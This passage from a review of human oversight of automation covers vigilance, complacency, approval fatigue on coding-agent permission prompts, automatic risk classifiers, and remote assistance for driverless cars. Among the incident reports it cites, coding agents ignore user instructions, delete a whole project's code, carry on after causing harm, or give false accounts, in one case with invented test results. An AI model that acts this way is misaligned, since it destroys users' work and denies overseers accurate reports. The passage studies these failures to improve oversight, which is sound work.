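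Breaks improve detection, at least in the laboratory. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in detection, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. In 1958 Jenkins gave people a 30-second break every five minutes, which markedly reduced the decline.

Rotating supervisors should help for the same reason. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both breaks and rotation for people who oversee software agents, but they don't report how many more errors people catch when they do this. But with rotation, each new supervisor has to work out what the system is doing. Someone watching robots can hand over while the robots are parked, but a long software job may have no such pause.

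Researchers still disagree about why detection falls. A tired supervisor might be less able to tell faults from normal behaviour (lower *sensitivity*), might need more evidence before acting, or might have *lapses*, when they stop paying attention altogether. *The vigilance decrement* traces the dispute to two conflicting studies from 1963. Broadbent and Gregory found that people became more cautious, while Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. In 1995 See and colleagues combined 138 test conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority.

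Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that modern tests can make caution look like lost sensitivity. Someone who becomes more cautious should produce fewer hits and fewer false alarms. But many tests are so easy that people raise almost no false alarms to begin with, so only the hits can fall. The sensitivity measure, d′, then drops even if sensitivity hasn't changed. To test this, they asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals and gave one group some decoy words for creatures without four legs. Looking only at responses to targets and decoys, they found that people became more cautious but no worse at telling the two apart.

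Fraulini and colleagues disputed this argument in 2017, on both theory and method. McCarley and Yamani (2021) then varied the strength of the signals to estimate the three causes separately, and found evidence for all of them. In 2022, Román-Caballero and colleagues applied this method to data from a large earlier study and found that lapses accounted for what had looked like lost sensitivity.

Why a supervisor misses risky movements matters to a deployer because different causes call for different remedies. A sharper video feed could help a supervisor who can no longer tell a risky movement from a safe one, but it won't help one whose mind has wandered. Breaks are a sensible choice while the question is open, since experiments showed that they improve detection whatever the cause.

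### Complacency

Supervisors can also miss faults because they have come to trust the machine, which researchers call *complacency*. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a test of this on 24 adults using a simple flight simulator. Participants used a joystick to keep a moving target centred and managed the fuel levels by hand, while a program monitored four gauges and corrected any that went out of range. The gauges malfunctioned 16 times every 10 minutes, and participants had 10 seconds to correct any malfunction that the program missed.

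For some participants, the program always caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions, and for others it always caught 9. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9 every 10 minutes. Participants whose program alternated soon caught more than 80% of its misses. Those whose program stayed the same caught far fewer, and it made no difference whether the program caught 14 or 9. When the researchers switched the program off for the last 20 minutes, these participants improved but still did worse than the others.

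Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported experiments with 40 people who supervised a program that monitored gauges. When participants had other tasks as well, those whose program had constant reliability caught fewer of its failures than those whose program varied in reliability, and this gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When they had only the gauges to watch, participants caught the failures very efficiently in both conditions. Trusting the automation seems to be most harmful when the supervisor has other work to do. A programmer who answers email while an agent edits code is in much the same position as the participants with several tasks.

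The 1992 instructions may have encouraged some of the inattention, since they told participants to focus on the two manual tasks as well as to supervise the gauges. But both groups received the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain the difference between them. How far the result applies to modern systems is less clear, because even the better program missed one malfunction in eight, which would be unacceptable in a car. The researchers thought complacency could also limit performance when automation was 99 to 100% reliable, but did not test this.

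Experience doesn't seem to be enough to protect operators from complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports complacency in both novices and experts and concludes that simple practice doesn't overcome it. It also concludes that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias.

Giving the work back to the supervisor now and then is a more practical way to keep them alert than making the robot fail at random. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tried this in 1996 with a similar flight simulator. Participants took over the automated monitoring task for 10 minutes in the middle of the experiment, and afterwards they detected significantly more of the automation's failures than people who had never taken over. This is some of the most direct evidence that any remedy for complacency improves detection, although the experiment covered hours of work rather than months.

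A partly automated car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and step in when needed. Casner (2019), in *What Do We Tell Drivers*, observes that drivers have had little education about these systems beyond extra pages in an owner's manual that few people read. In airline cockpits, automation prevented many common kinds of crash but also led to new kinds.

Cars can monitor a driver's attention, using a camera to track the eyes or sensors in the wheel to detect the hands, and remind a driver who stops supervising. Victor and colleagues (2018) tested such reminders on a track with 76 drivers, who supervised a highly reliable car for about half an hour before it failed to avoid a stationary car or a bag in its path. The reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle, although the researchers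 had told them about the car's limits. Victor and colleagues concluded that drivers had expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

Attention monitoring made drivers watch the road better, but it did not ensure that they stepped in. A gaze camera can't detect whether a driver understands that they need to act. Monitoring could still prevent crashes like the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, where the safety driver of a test car was looking away from the road.

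Attention monitoring for software agents would have to rely on other signs. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much, or disagree with the agent less often as the day goes on. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing properly. For example, a programmer who knows that review time is measured can leave the window open while doing something else. Mitchell and colleagues present no evidence that this monitoring improves detection.

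### Losing track of the system

A supervisor who notices a fault still needs *situation awareness* to deal with it. This means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. People who only watch an automated system tend to lose some of this awareness, and may then respond slowly or choose the wrong remedy. Researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop performance problem*.

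Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The pilots could have noticed a sudden failure, but this one was gradual, and the autopilot hid it by compensating with the rudder until it no longer could. The aircraft then stalled and fell thousands of feet, and the crew recovered it only seconds before it would have hit the sea.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied the problem with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, helped people choose. When the expert system failed, people took longer to make decisions, and this delay was associated with low situation awareness. The loss of awareness was smaller for people who had kept more control over the task. They concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively working out an answer to passively processing the machine's. They measured decision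 speed after the failure, so their result is about recovery and doesn't show whether people would have noticed a failure on their own.

One response is to automate only part of the job. Kaber and Endsley divided a task into monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out, and split these functions between person and computer in ten ways. Thirty students used the arrangements in a simulation where they had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of the screen. In some trials, the computer handed over full control three times, for a minute each time, to simulate a failure. In others, the researchers froze the screen at random moments and asked the students what was happening and what would happen next.

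While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes when they made the plans and the computer helped carry them out. They dealt with fewer when the computer also helped generate plans, so more automation is not always an improvement, even when nothing fails. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) adds that people recovered less well from a failure if the computer had been carrying out the actions, which was the kind of help that worked best in normal operation. Neither paper establishes that partial automation makes people better at detecting faults, because when the computer failed, it handed control to the student.

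Varying the level of automation over time may avoid some of this trade-off. In another experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues had 24 people do three flight tasks by hand for 10 minutes, then with one task automated for 10 minutes, and then by hand again. Automating one task improved performance on some of the others, though the benefit shrank with practice. Participants did no worse when they returned to manual control. But while a task was automated, they reported only 25 to 50% of the small deviations the researchers had built into it. People can apparently return to manual work quickly after 10 minutes of automation, even if they haven't watched it closely.

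### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

A pilot or plant operator may work with automation for decades, far longer than any of these experiments. The cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge considered what this does to a person's skill in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate.
2. The operator keeps the parts that designers could not automate, and must also monitor the machine and take over when it fails.
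3. Operators learn to handle difficult situations by regularly doing the work.
4. Automation takes away most of that regular work.
5. The operator therefore faces the hardest cases with the least practice, and needs more training than before.

A more reliable machine leaves its operators less prepared to take over. Operators at a chemical plant that needs manual control once a week stay in practice, but if the plant needs it only once in five years, the person on duty may never have done it, and whatever made the automation fail is likely to be unusual.

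A more reliable system can be safer even if its supervisor, with less practice, catches a smaller share of its faults. Suppose an old system produces 100 dangerous faults a year and a well-practised supervisor catches 90 of them, so 10 do harm. A new system produces 10 a year and its out-of-practice supervisor catches only 4, so 6 do harm. But a deployer who assumed that the supervisor would still catch 90% would expect only one harmful fault a year, and might run the system in places where six are unacceptable.

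The third step is the easiest to challenge, since people don't have to practise on the real system. Airlines can train pilots in simulators, where instructors can repeat an engine failure as often as they like. That supports Bainbridge's conclusion about training, but it also makes loss of skill partly a matter of cost. A deployer who adopts automation to save on staff may not want to pay operators to practise work that the machine normally does. Simulated practice also works best for failures that somebody has anticipated. An operator who has rehearsed 20 known faults may recognise them faster but still not know what to do when a new one appears.

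### Whether software agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to software agents and reach a stronger conclusion, that "oversight degrades the overseer". A programmer who supervises a coding agent has to follow its plan, its use of tools and a large amount of generated code. Because the agent writes the code, the programmer gets less practice at writing it and finding errors in it. The programmer also gets used to approving permission requests. They think that after some months the programmer will be less able to judge the agent's work than at the start.

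They draw on several kinds of evidence:

- *Observations of experienced developers.* Some treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would actually do, or assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This shows that skilled people take shortcuts, but they may have been just as willing to take them in their first week.
- *Research on learning and skill.* Studies of sustained AI use in various fields report weaker critical thinking and loss of skill. Using AI to do a task is not quite the same as overseeing it, however, and someone who carefully reads an agent's code might also learn from it.
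- *Brain recordings.* Early evidence suggests that people who write essays with a language model have lower brain connectivity while they do so. The researchers did not measure how well people catch an agent's mistakes, and lower connectivity could simply mean that the task was easier.
- *Personal accounts.* Developers describe the work as tedious and say they feel distant from code they have to review. These accounts can reveal a problem early, but they can't separate boredom from lost ability.

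The evidence, along with decades of research on other automation, makes loss of skill plausible but does not show that overseeing agents causes it. Showing this would require following overseers for months, ideally alongside similar people who kept doing the work themselves, and testing both groups with errors planted in the agent's output.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three alternative views, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people documents to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way, which is much harder to follow. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The comparison with search engines is weak, but that doesn't show that people can't adapt. For example, a programmer who has lost a folder to an agent's mistake may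 read the next deletion request carefully.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the view that better tools, with clearer explanations and fuller logs, will solve the problem, but they point out that explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust. A better display also can't fix a reviewer's fatigue or lack of competence. The test-track results are consistent with this, since some drivers hit the obstacle even though they had a clear view of it.

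The last view is that overseers will become unnecessary once developers can make agents reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet demonstrated such reliability, and that safety rules already require oversight. If faults became rarer but did not disappear, the supervisor's job would become harder in one respect, because a smaller share of alarms would be real and people would have less practice handling faults.

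To preserve skill, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI. Similar periods of manual work improved detection in the flight simulator, but they don't report testing the recommendation with software agents. They also mention early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. A company that wants its programmers to write code unaided one day a week may therefore have to insist on it, and accept that less work gets done that day.

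## Approving actions and reviewing finished work

The software around an agent can hold back an action until an approver consents. The approver has two advantages over a supervisor: they get a prompt when there is something to review, and the agent waits while they think. But a long job can produce hundreds of requests, nearly all of them harmless, and each one delays the work.

### What the prompt shows

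A coding agent consists of a language model and a *harness*, the program that carries out the model's requests on the user's computer. Suppose the model's next step is a command that deletes old files. The harness checks the command against its rules, then runs it, refuses it or shows it to the user for approval. A typical approval prompt displays the command and lets the user allow it once, allow it and stop being asked about similar commands, or refuse it.

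*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user told the agent to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a dense shell script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched for the result. The user could have judged the one-word change at a glance if the prompt had shown it. One of the options was to allow the editing command without further prompts.

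Short commands can be just as hard to judge. A programmer who approves a routine command to build a project may not know that an attacker has tampered with one of the libraries the project uses. The build could then read the programmer's secret login key, and the approval prompt would not show this.

Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of coding agents that had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had a flaw that could let this happen. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the users had approved everything automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt gave them too little information (some reports belong to both groups). The reports show ways that approval fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails, because people are more likely to report problems than uneventful sessions.

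A standing permission removes later prompts for a whole class of commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered any Python program, for example, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. About 62% of users had either switched prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

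Someone who grants a standing permission has usually looked at one harmless command, but also consents to later ones they haven't seen. They are no longer in the loop for those commands, and are on the loop only if they keep watching.

### How many dangerous commands people catch

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users refuse 3% of permission requests, and takes this as a sign that many people approve by reflex. The figure alone can't establish that, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect approver would refuse only 0.1% of them. Users refuse 39% of the agent's plans, but this doesn't measure how well they detect danger either, since they may simply want a different design.

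Researchers need commands they know to be dangerous to measure a catch rate. Anthropic reports such an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, recruited by a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers refused it, a catch rate of 13.6%.

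Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts. This fits *approval fatigue*, in which people who have answered many similar requests stop reading them. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. The testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

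The testers had nothing to lose if a command destroyed their test environment. A programmer with a year's work on the disk might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were plainly dangerous, so the catch rate could be lower in ordinary work, where the harm is often hidden. The experiment is strong evidence that most people can approve an obviously dangerous command when it appears among routine ones, but deployers can't rely on its catch rate in other settings.

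Anthropic published these results to support a change to its own product. In August 2026 it began replacing most permission prompts with a separate program that assesses each action and blocks those it classes as risky. This program blocked 89% of the commands the testers saw. The company doesn't report how many harmless commands the program or the testers stopped in the experiment, and a program can reach a high catch rate just by blocking many commands.

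Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automatic check in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But a language model graded the harm, and users who opted for the automatic check may have been doing different work from those who didn't. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

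### Adding a second approver

A deployer might respond to a low catch rate by requiring two people to consent. If each catches 13.6% of dangerous commands and they decide independently, a command gets through only if both miss it:

joint catch rate = 1 − (1 − 0.136)² ≈ 0.25

By the same formula, it would take about 15 independent approvers to match the automatic check.

Even 25% is probably too optimistic, because some dangerous commands are harder to recognise than others. Suppose a fifth of them look alarming, and an approver catches 60% of these but only 2% of the rest. The average catch rate is still 13.6%. Two approvers would catch 84% of the alarming commands and 4% of the others, or about 20% overall. The second approver helps less here because most of the commands the first one misses are hard to recognise.

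In Anthropic's results, too, the testers were more likely to catch commands that the automatic check also caught. They caught 137 of the 937 commands that the check blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it let through (5%). Adding a tester to the check would therefore have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

An approver who knows that a colleague has already consented may also look less closely, just as each of the two overseers in the hiring example could leave the responsibility to the other. Both approvers read the same prompt, so neither can judge an effect that the prompt leaves out. The second person would probably add more by checking something else, such as the list of files that the command would change.

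### Plans, steps and interruptions

A user can review a plan before the agent starts, instead of judging one command at a time. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked for the same company as the researchers, in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Some drafted plans with the agent, because it is easier to change a design than finished code. They also divided large jobs into small parts that they could test separately, which left the agent fewer decisions on its own.

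A developer can judge a plan more easily than single commands, because they can compare it with what they want and have only one to read. But a plan to "remove unused files" can be sensible even if the agent later picks the wrong files. One of the developers nevertheless looked only at the plan and the final result.

Agents depart from their instructions often enough that approving only the plan is risky. In 56 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the model had not followed the user's instructions. In some cases the session had grown so long that the instructions were no longer in the text the model was working from, so even a model that obeyed every instruction in that text would have failed. One user asked an agent to delete only the files the agent had created, and it deleted all of the project's code. A user who has approved a plan therefore still needs a chance to stop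 steps that can't be undone.

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer actions individually and interrupt the agent more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, from usage data Anthropic published in February 2026, that new users auto-approve every action in about 20% of sessions and that this share rises with experience. People with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text. Anthropic attributes both trends to a change in strategy, with new users more likely to approve each action beforehand.

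Experienced users thus move from being in the loop to being on the loop. Their higher rate of interruptions doesn't show that they catch more errors. An agent that runs without asking for approval may get more done in each turn, which leaves more to interrupt, and people also interrupt to add a detail or because they have changed their minds. Users who stop approving each step also face the supervisor's problem of staying alert. Most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning while it worked. Their tasks were usually small and soon finished, so they checked the result instead.

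### Errors that pass the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people check an agent's finished code. Thirty-six participants completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks, and in two others it had a visible defect, which made the automatic tests fail and was pointed out in a comment. In the remaining two it had a *silent defect*, which broke a requirement but still passed the tests. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

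Participants readily identified the visible defects, as expected, since they couldn't hand in their work until the tests passed. They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

One task was to calculate a customer's balance, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. For all the silent defects together, the researchers recorded how far participants got:

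| What participants did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced a result that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

Nearly all participants checked something, but many only reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code. The largest drop was therefore between checking at all and checking a risk that mattered. Counting clicks or test runs would be a poor way for a deployer to measure how well people review. Time spent was a better sign. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone on the repair.

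Success also depended on the defect, ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on another. This is another reason to doubt that two reviewers would miss different things. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, but the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

After participants saw, halfway through, which of their first three solutions had failed, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though they may simply have learned to expect a trap. Seeing a visible failure seemed to have a shorter effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only weak evidence that renewed caution fades quickly.

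The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also took shortcuts. They relied on plans and passing tests, and many skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. They tended to trust the agent most when they knew least about the subject. One released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding it looked right. Another gained confidence when two agents gave similar answers, although two agents, like two annotators, can make the same mistake.

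The shortcuts are understandable, since developers who ask an agent to fix one error have to review the code again in case the agent has changed something else. But not everyone took them. One developer approved every line of code for serious projects because colleagues would base decisions on how the code worked. Another let the agent run freely on prototypes, where a hidden error would do little harm.

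### Whether reviewers become too lenient

In many software projects, programmers propose a change through a *pull request*, which someone else reviews before the change becomes part of the project. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each person's record to 36.8% in the later part. Most of the remaining reviews were comments, not refusals. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

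This could be *habituation*, in which reviewers look less closely because little has gone wrong. It could also be justified trust, since all four main agents in the study received updates that year and may have written better code. Yu and colleagues favour habituation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. They argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more but inspect the code as thoroughly as before.

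That argument wrongly treats comments as a measure of inspection. A reviewer who reads a good change carefully and finds nothing wrong has little to write, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments.

Other comparisons rule out some explanations but not this one. The approval rate for human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents' pull requests did not get shorter either. The median time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but much of this was probably time in a queue. Only one agent, GitHub's Copilot, had a statistically clear rise in approvals, of 9.1 percentage points.

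The number of defects that reviewers let through would settle the question, but Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. They recommend rotating reviewers and taking a second look when someone has approved many changes in a row. If the second reviewer also checked a random sample of approved changes, the team would learn how many defects the first reviewer had missed and whether that number was rising.

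### Clearer displays and more confidence

Reviewers may also miss errors because the record of an agent's work is long and tedious. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this problem, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent in these studies carries out tasks in a web browser and displays a log of its steps with screenshots.

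In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer.

The second study tested shorter summaries. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The two summaries were used with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. But participants' explanations suggest that the type of summary also mattered. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart mostly shows the process, which can be right even when the final price is wrong.

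For the last study, the researchers linked the requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the log. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the ordinary log. Overall accuracy was 77% instead of 73%, too small a difference to mean much with 12 people. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary log. The green ticks may partly explain this, because they looked like a separate check but appeared next to every requirement the agent had reported as met, even when the report was false.

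A better display can also make the work more bearable without making it feel worthwhile. The tutors who reviewed the AI learning assistant's conversations told Faas and colleagues that the task was repetitive and its goal unclear. When the researchers changed the interface, tutors liked a filter for choosing which conversations to read and a page for sharing odd ones with colleagues, but they still doubted that their comments mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can't fix this if reviewers never see what their work changes. They studied the quality of the work, not how many errors the tutors caught, so the effect on catch rates is unknown. Telling reviewers what happened after they reported a fault would still be an inexpensive improvement.

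### What an approver needs to see

An approver needs to see what an action will do, or has provisionally done, and not just the command. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes in temporary storage and leaves the original files alone until the user accepts the changes. The user reviews a list of files the agent has added, changed, renamed or deleted. Reading a secret key can't be undone this way, so the system prompts the user in advance about access to sensitive files.

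In 8 of 11 tests with hidden harmful side effects, YoloFS let the agents detect and undo the damage. In the other 3, the changes seemed to the agent to fit the task, and they stayed in temporary storage, where the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as usual with fewer prompts. These results are mostly about what the agents corrected. A user who faces 300 changed files may still accept them all without reading them.

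| What the approver judges | What is easy to see | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A single command | The exact instruction, before it runs | Its effects, and its place in the whole job |
| A plan | The aim and the design, before work starts | Departures from the plan and later decisions |
| Changes in temporary storage | The files that would change, before the change is final | What the agent has read or sent elsewhere |
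| Finished work | The complete result | Untested errors, and harm done along the way |

Reviewers also need evidence that doesn't come from the agent. Among the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent had responded to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account in 11%, in one case with invented test results. A list of changed files from the file system and a price on the aquarium's own website don't depend on the agent's account. Tests are weaker evidence if the agent wrote them, because it may have misunderstood the task in the same way when writing the code and the tests. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that people could stop reading an agent's code if they took full responsibility for the tests. That would work only if the tests covered everything the software had to do, and the silent defects show how easy it is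 to miss a requirement.

Finally, each decision has to be large enough to deserve attention and small enough to understand. A programmer who spends 5 seconds on each of 100 prompts gives them about 8 minutes. The same 8 minutes would allow 2 minutes each for the plan, a request to read a secret key, a permanent deletion and the final set of changes. This requires the deployer to let harmless and reversible actions run without a prompt, and to accept that some of them will be mistakes. The high refusal rate for plans suggests that people think harder about larger decisions. But Anthropic planted dangerous commands only in single prompts, so its experiment doesn't show whether people would catch more of them in a plan.

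The options an operator is given matter as well as the size of the decision. Participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval, instead of only accepting or refusing. A programmer who agrees with nine deletions out of ten, but can answer only "yes" or "no", must either lose the tenth file or hold up the other nine deletions.

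## Handling the cases the system passes on

Exception handling is meant to involve a person only when the system needs help, whereas an approval prompt appears for every action of a certain kind. A driverless taxi may cross hundreds of junctions by itself and request help only at one where the traffic lights are out. This works only if the right cases reach a person and somebody is free to answer them.

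### Which cases to refer

Developers have several ways to decide what a person should see:

- *A confidence threshold* refers any case in which the system's estimated chance of being right is too low.
- *A rule on stakes* refers cases by type, such as every payment above £10,000, however confident the system is.
- *A novelty detector* refers inputs unlike those in the training data, as ThriftyDAgger's novelty trigger does.
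- *A learned model of the person* refers cases in which the person is more likely than the system to be right.

C. K. Chow worked out the best confidence threshold for programs that recognise printed characters, in papers of 1957 and 1970. Chow's rule weighs the cost of asking against the loss from a mistake:

refer if: system's chance of error > referral cost / loss from an error

Suppose a program decides benefit claims, a wrong decision costs £1,000, and a caseworker's review costs £20. The program should refer a claim if its chance of error is above 2%, which means below 98% confidence. This assumes that the caseworker is always right. For a fallible caseworker, the rule becomes:

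refer if: system's chance of error > person's chance of error + referral cost / loss from an error

If a wrong decision costs £1,000, a review costs £20 and caseworkers get 5% of claims wrong, the program should refer any claim where its own chance of error is above 0.05 + 20/1,000 = 0.07. That means referring claims below 93% confidence. At 90% confidence, the program's own decision has an expected cost of £100, while a referral has an expected cost of £70, made up of £20 for the review and £50 for the chance that the caseworker is wrong. At 95% confidence, the program's own decision has an expected cost of only £50, which is less than the £70 for a referral.

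Higher stakes raise the confidence threshold below which the program should refer a claim to a person, but never above 95%. With a loss of £100,000, the threshold is 94.98%. A deployer who sends every high-stakes case to a person is therefore assuming that the person is more accurate, or wants a person to decide for another reason, such as accountability.

The human error rate must be measured on the cases that people actually receive. Caseworkers who get 5% of all claims wrong might get 20% of the difficult ones wrong, which would lower the threshold to 78%. The cost of a referral also varies. If every caseworker is busy and the delay raises it to £200, the program should refer only claims below 75% confidence.

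### Learning when to defer

A single threshold treats people as equally good at everything. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag trained one program both to answer and to decide when to leave the answer to a person. Its possible outputs are the ordinary answers plus "defer", and their probabilities add up to 1. For each training example, the developer needs the correct answer and the answer a person gave. Training then reduces this loss:

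loss = −ln(probability of the correct answer) − ln(probability of "defer"), where the second term counts only if the person was right

Suppose that in one kind of case the program's best answer is right 70% of the time and the person is right 90%. The loss is lowest when the program assigns probabilities in the same proportions, 0.37 to its best answer and 0.47 to "defer", so it defers. If people are right only 60% of the time, perhaps because the picture is dark, "defer" gets 0.38 and the best answer gets 0.44, so the program answers by itself. Mozannar and Sontag proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough program, minimising this loss leads the program to defer exactly when the person is more likely to be right.

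The method depends on the quality of its record of human answers. To build that record, the developer has to pay people to answer many examples that the program will later handle alone. A program that has learned the strengths of experienced day staff may also pass the wrong cases to a tired night shift.

None of these methods reliably refers cases that the system gets wrong with high confidence. Suppose the benefits program gets 300 of 10,000 claims wrong, 200 with confidence below 93%, which go to caseworkers, and 100 with confidence above it. Caseworkers who are right 95% of the time correct about 190 of the errors they see. The other 100 take effect without review, so caseworkers correct 63% of all the errors, and even perfect caseworkers could correct only 67%. A learned deferral model also misses confident errors if its training data contained none of that kind. A novelty detector helps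 if the input looks unusual, but it misses a confident mistake about a familiar-looking claim. To find such mistakes, the deployer also has to have people check a random sample of the confident decisions.

### What remote assistants may do

A driverless taxi has nobody inside who could take over, so the cases it passes on go to remote assistants. Seven companies, including the driverless lorry operator Aurora (2026), described these assistants' work in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office, compares the letters and adds figures from follow-up questions.

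| Company | What assistants may do | Remote driving | Where they work | One-way network delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice when a lorry requests it | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour | No | Michigan | 0.10–0.14 s |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | No | Nevada | 0.30 s from the vehicle, 0.08 s back |
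| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | No | United States | 0.20 s |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car a short distance | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | No | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 0.15 s in the US, 0.25 s from abroad (medians) |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | No | United States | 0.33 s at worst |

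Advising a car can come close to driving it. Waymo's letter mentions a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, with its wheels at a fixed angle. The company says nobody has used it outside training.

Network delay, which Markey's office treats as a serious risk along with overseas staff, is dangerous in remote driving but matters much less when a stationary car is waiting for an answer. Waymo reports that advice arrives on average within "a matter of seconds" of a request, including the time the assistant needs to look and reply, so another tenth of a second from the Philippines adds little. The staff there don't handle collisions or other complex emergencies, which go to a team based entirely in the United States.

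Every company told Markey that its vehicles can refuse unsafe advice. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a case that tests this claim. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, and nobody crashed.

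Markey's office asks whether the assistant held a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. Neither explanation is likely, since the assistant worked in the United States and the bus was standing still. The car had first responded by stopping, and referring the case to the assistant led to a worse result.

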